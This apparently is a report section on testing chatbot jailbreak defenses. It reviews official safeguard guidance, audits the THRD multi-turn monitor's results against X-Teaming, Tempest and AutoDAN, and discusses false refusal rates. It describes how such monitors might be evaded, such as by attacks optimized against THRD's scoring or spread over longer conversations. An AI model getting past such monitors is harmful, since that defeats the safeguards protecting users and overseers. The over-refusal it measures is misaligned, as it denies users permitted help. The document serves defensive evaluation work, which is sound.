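The five signs of gradient masking are also incomplete. Popovic and colleagues found a defense that showed none of them and still failed. They recommend adding the attack that broke it to the test, but warn that even the expanded test may miss some cases.

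A checklist shows which kinds of test someone ran, but not how good the attacks were. The shop could write a careful threat model, design one feeble attack on its monitor, report honestly that the attack failed, and fill in every row of the table above. A complete checklist therefore only means the claim deserves a closer look, though a missing item is a good reason to doubt it. Carlini's team thought outsiders should keep retesting defenses even if every developer followed all of the team's advice. They counted only one paper retesting existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

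### What official guidance asks for

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute set out a five-step process for evaluating safeguards. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists them, documents evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The Institute's summary names red-teaming, static tests on existing datasets and automated robustness tests as possible kinds of evidence. A developer could therefore follow the steps with static tests alone, without any adaptive testing. The Institute also encourages developers to have third parties gather or assess the evidence.

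In its section on fooling classifiers, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning states that defenses "need to be evaluated against strong adaptive attacks". Its section on defending chatbots against their users doesn't repeat this, but warns that evaluations may miss weaknesses and recommends continuing to test after release. NIST describes the taxonomy as voluntary guidelines. In May 2026, the OECD's register of AI policies still listed the March 2025 edition, under the title *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026).

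A second NIST document comes closer to describing an adaptive test of a chatbot. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025), recommends red-teaming safeguards with people chosen for their ability to get past them. The testers should know at least as much about the system as a real attacker could, and the developer should state anything the testers don't know about the safeguards' design. If real attackers would have more time or money, the developer can compensate by giving testers extra access or splitting a hard task into parts.

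The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary too, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Companies that sign it commit to safety measures that hold up well enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. A company would find it hard to show this using only old attacks, but the commitment doesn't require tests by an attacker who knows the defense.

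| Guidance | Status | Adaptive tests of chatbot defenses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, five steps | Voluntary | Optional, as one kind of evidence among several |
| NIST, taxonomy | Voluntary | Absent from the chatbot section, though recommended for classifiers |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute, misuse draft | Voluntary draft | Recommended in substance |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary commitments | Implied but not spelled out |

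A developer can therefore say it followed official guidance even if it never tested its defense against an adaptive attacker. Buyers who want such a test have to ask for it.

### An audit of THRD

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, present a defense against multi-turn jailbreaks that requires no further training of the protected model. THRD uses three prompts. One scores the latest message for risk from 1 to 5. Another decides whether the conversation so far looks like an attack, and the last decides whether the previous reply might help someone do harm. THRD then combines the results:

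$$F_i = R_i + \left(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\right)\sqrt{\alpha h_{i-1}^2 + \beta r_{i-1}^2}$$

*Rᵢ* is the score for message *i*. The values *h* and *r* are the judgments of the history and the reply from the turn before. Each is zero if its check found nothing wrong and a fixed positive number otherwise, and *α* and *β* are their weights. The part in brackets shrinks as *Rᵢ* grows, so the earlier turns count most when the latest message looks harmless. THRD adds a penalty if the total hasn't fallen over three turns in a row. It answers normally up to a total of 2 and cautiously up to 3.5. Above that, it refuses the message and everything after it in the conversation.

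The first six rows of the main results table give attack success rates for goals from HarmBench and AdvBench, and the last row gives the false refusal rate on XSTest, a set of prompts used to check for exaggerated caution.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B alone | Qwen2.5-7B with THRD | Llama-3-8B alone | Llama-3-8B with THRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming, HarmBench | 100% | 4.0% | 86.7% | 1.6% |
| X-Teaming, AdvBench | 98.0% | 1.3% | 92.0% | 0.2% |
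| Tempest, HarmBench | 84.3% | 2.1% | 84.7% | 0.6% |
| Tempest, AdvBench | 90.0% | 0.5% | 73.0% | 1.0% |
| AutoDAN, HarmBench | 76.9% | 0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN, AdvBench | 81.0% | 0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| False refusals, XSTest | 9.6% | 12.4% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

Both target models are small and date from 2024. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that THRD depends partly on how well the model running its three prompts can reason, so the results may be better or worse with other models.

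**Attacks.** The choice of attacks has two strengths. All three usually succeeded without THRD, so their failure against it shows that the defense had an effect. X-Teaming and Tempest also react to the target's replies, which makes them harder to stop than a list of old prompts. When the researchers switched off the permanent refusal, X-Teaming's success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 1.59% to 5.15%, so some attacks recovered after a refusal if THRD let them continue.

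But the paper reports no attacks designed or adapted to beat THRD. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that attacks might work better if they were optimized against THRD's prompts or scoring, or spread over much longer conversations. X-Teaming had at most seven turns, and THRD caught nearly all its attacks within the first three. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that current attacks escalate fairly predictably. The low success rates may therefore be due as much to predictable attacks as to a strong defense. An adaptive test would give the attacker THRD's full design and a longer conversation, and report the attacker's success rate at several budgets.

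The AdvBench tests used 100 requests, so the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded in a single run would be a whole-number percentage. The 0.2% success rate must therefore either count something else, such as attempts, or average several runs. The main text doesn't say which, and a rate per attempt could make THRD look stronger than a rate per request.

GPT-4o was the only judge of the attacks, and it also wrote X-Teaming's strategies. Using a language model as the judge was sensible, because THRD often gives a safe but detailed answer that a search for refusal phrases would count as a successful attack. Ma and colleagues report that people who labeled a random sample of conversations largely agreed with GPT-4o, but the main text doesn't give the sample size or agreement rate.

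THRD increases false refusals by a modest 2.8 percentage points on each model. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B may slightly understate the increase because it comes from the best of several versions of the risk-scoring prompt. A bigger problem is that the test uses single prompts, while THRD's harshest measure refuses every later message in a conversation after one false alarm, however harmless those messages are. A fair test would include long, innocent conversations that gradually approach a sensitive subject, such as a student's increasingly detailed questions about a war.

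The two rival defenses, PROACT and SAGE, were built for single messages, and the researchers applied them to each turn separately. THRD did far better than both against X-Teaming. When Tempest attacked Qwen2.5-7B with HarmBench goals, 2.6% of attacks succeeded against PROACT and 2.1% against THRD, so reading the conversation's history may have added little in that test. The results don't show how THRD compares with other monitors that read whole conversations.

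Some of the smaller findings could also be due to chance. Ma and colleagues shuffled the conversation history to test whether THRD uses the order of the turns. Tempest's success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 0.8% to 1.2%, and they take this as confirmation. But the same attack succeeded 1.0% of the time in the main results, where the history was in order.

The strongest conclusion these tests support is that, on two small models, THRD cut the measured success rate of two existing multi-turn attacks from at least 73% to at most 4%, and stopped one single-turn attack completely. GPT-4o was the judge, and false refusals of single prompts rose by 2.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that THRD works against those attacks in their standard form. The tests don't show how well it would work against an attacker who had read the paper, so the claim that THRD effectively defends against "adaptive"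 attacks holds only if "adaptive" means reacting to replies.

### Do adaptive tests cost too much?

A small team may not be able to pay for weeks of expert red-teaming, but it can run a first adaptive test of its own defense with less work than anyone else because it already has a working copy. Outsiders have to rebuild a defense before they can attack it. Carlini and colleagues report that in the 2018 study of image defenses, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as testing them. If the team releases its code, it also saves the next tester most of the work.

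Computing time needn't be a major obstacle either. THRD's checks take about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single consumer graphics card. For the budget suggested for the shop, 100 chats of 40 turns each, the checks would take at most 17 to 25 hours, plus the time the models take to write their messages. Extra access can also partly replace money, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests in its draft. A tester who can see the monitor's risk scores may find in an afternoon what would take an outsider weeks.

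Skilled testers are still expensive, and some teams will only be able to afford a static test. They can publish the result, but a tight budget doesn't justify claiming more than the test shows.

### Do worst-case standards reject useful defenses?

Many real attackers are not experts. NIST reports that researchers found 100 deliberate attempts to fool a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or blurring an image, with no sign of the optimization methods common in research papers. A defense that stops such tricks has some value even if an expert could defeat it. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that much academic red-teaming pursues the wrong problems and calls for more attention to realistic attackers and clear product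 rules.

A defense that adaptive attackers can break may still be useful, but that is no reason to skip the adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues, who broke all thirteen defenses they targeted, said the underlying techniques might still have merit. They objected to claims of robustness that weren't backed by a strong adaptive test. A developer can claim that a filter stops casual misuse and support this with tests against casual attackers. An adaptive test also measures how much skill or effort it takes to get past the filter. Buyers need to know this because experts may share what they find.

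*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) lays out a safety case, which is a structured argument that a risk stays below a stated level. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces the example, describes using red-teaming to estimate how much effort an attacker needs to evade the safeguards. The developer can then ask how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. Such an argument can count an imperfect defense as reducing risk, but the estimate depends on how capable the red-teamers were. If they didn't know the safeguards' design, the effort actually needed could be much lower than they estimated.

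### Does publishing attacks help attackers?

Carlini and colleagues recommended releasing the code of new attacks, which made sense when the usual result was a mislabeled picture. Releasing a working jailbreak for questions about weapons is more dangerous. If anyone can download the target model, the developer can't withdraw the copies already in use.

Readers can evaluate a test without seeing the prompts if they have the threat model, the kinds of attack, the budgets, the success rates and the checks on the judge. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tested eight downloadable systems with single-turn attacks. It withholds operational details that could make attackers more capable but allows independent reviewers controlled access. The developer of a conversational defense could do the same with full transcripts.

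Software companies already have a similar arrangement for security bugs, where the finder tells the company first and publishes later. In September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far that approach can work for AI safeguards. In its draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to consider how long before or after the public they would learn of a weakness, and whether they could fix it quickly. There is more reason to publish the details soon after a fast fix, and to restrict them for longer if nobody can repair the weakness.

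Outsiders can't repeat a test that the developer keeps secret. Secrecy also protects developers from embarrassment, which tempts them to withhold more than safety requires. At a minimum, the developer should publish that an attack succeeded and how much effort it took, and let an independent reviewer confirm that the remaining details are too dangerous to publish.

### Wording a claim to match the evidence

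Words such as "robust" and "secure" cover everything from a replay of old prompts to a mathematical proof. More specific wording lets readers see what the developer tested:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Blocks these known attacks" | A static test that names the attacks, their settings and the judge |
| "Resisted attackers who learned from replies but didn't know the design" | Learning attackers that succeed when the defense is off |
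| "Withstood its developers' own informed attacks with this budget" | Attacks built for the final version, with an account of what failed and why |
| "Withstood informed outside attackers with this budget" | Independent testers with the full design, suitable access and a reason to succeed |
| "No attack within these limits can succeed" | A proof, or a check outside the model that makes the forbidden outcome impossible |

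THRD belongs in the second row, for X-Teaming and Tempest on the two models tested. The top claims in the table are still useful to readers worried mainly about copied attacks. The last claim can rarely be made for text, but the shop could come close for refunds if it checks that its payment program rejects every unconfirmed card without exception. Carlini and colleagues caution that proofs about image classifiers usually cover only a specific set of pictures, so a claim based on a proof should state the proof's limits.

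If attackers break the defense, the developer can report how much effort it took, for example "informed outside attackers needed about 30 hours to find a working attack". Such a report is more useful than a claim of success after a weak test, and it should include the number of testers.

"Withstood" is deliberately in the past tense. It describes what happened in a particular test, while "withstands" promises something about attackers who haven't tried yet. Each claim should also give the version, the date and the false refusal rate. The shop might write:

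> In November 2026, five outside testers who knew the full design of version 3 spent 50 hours and 4,000 messages trying to get a refund sent to an unconfirmed card. None succeeded. In 200 harmless test conversations, the assistant wrongly refused three customers.
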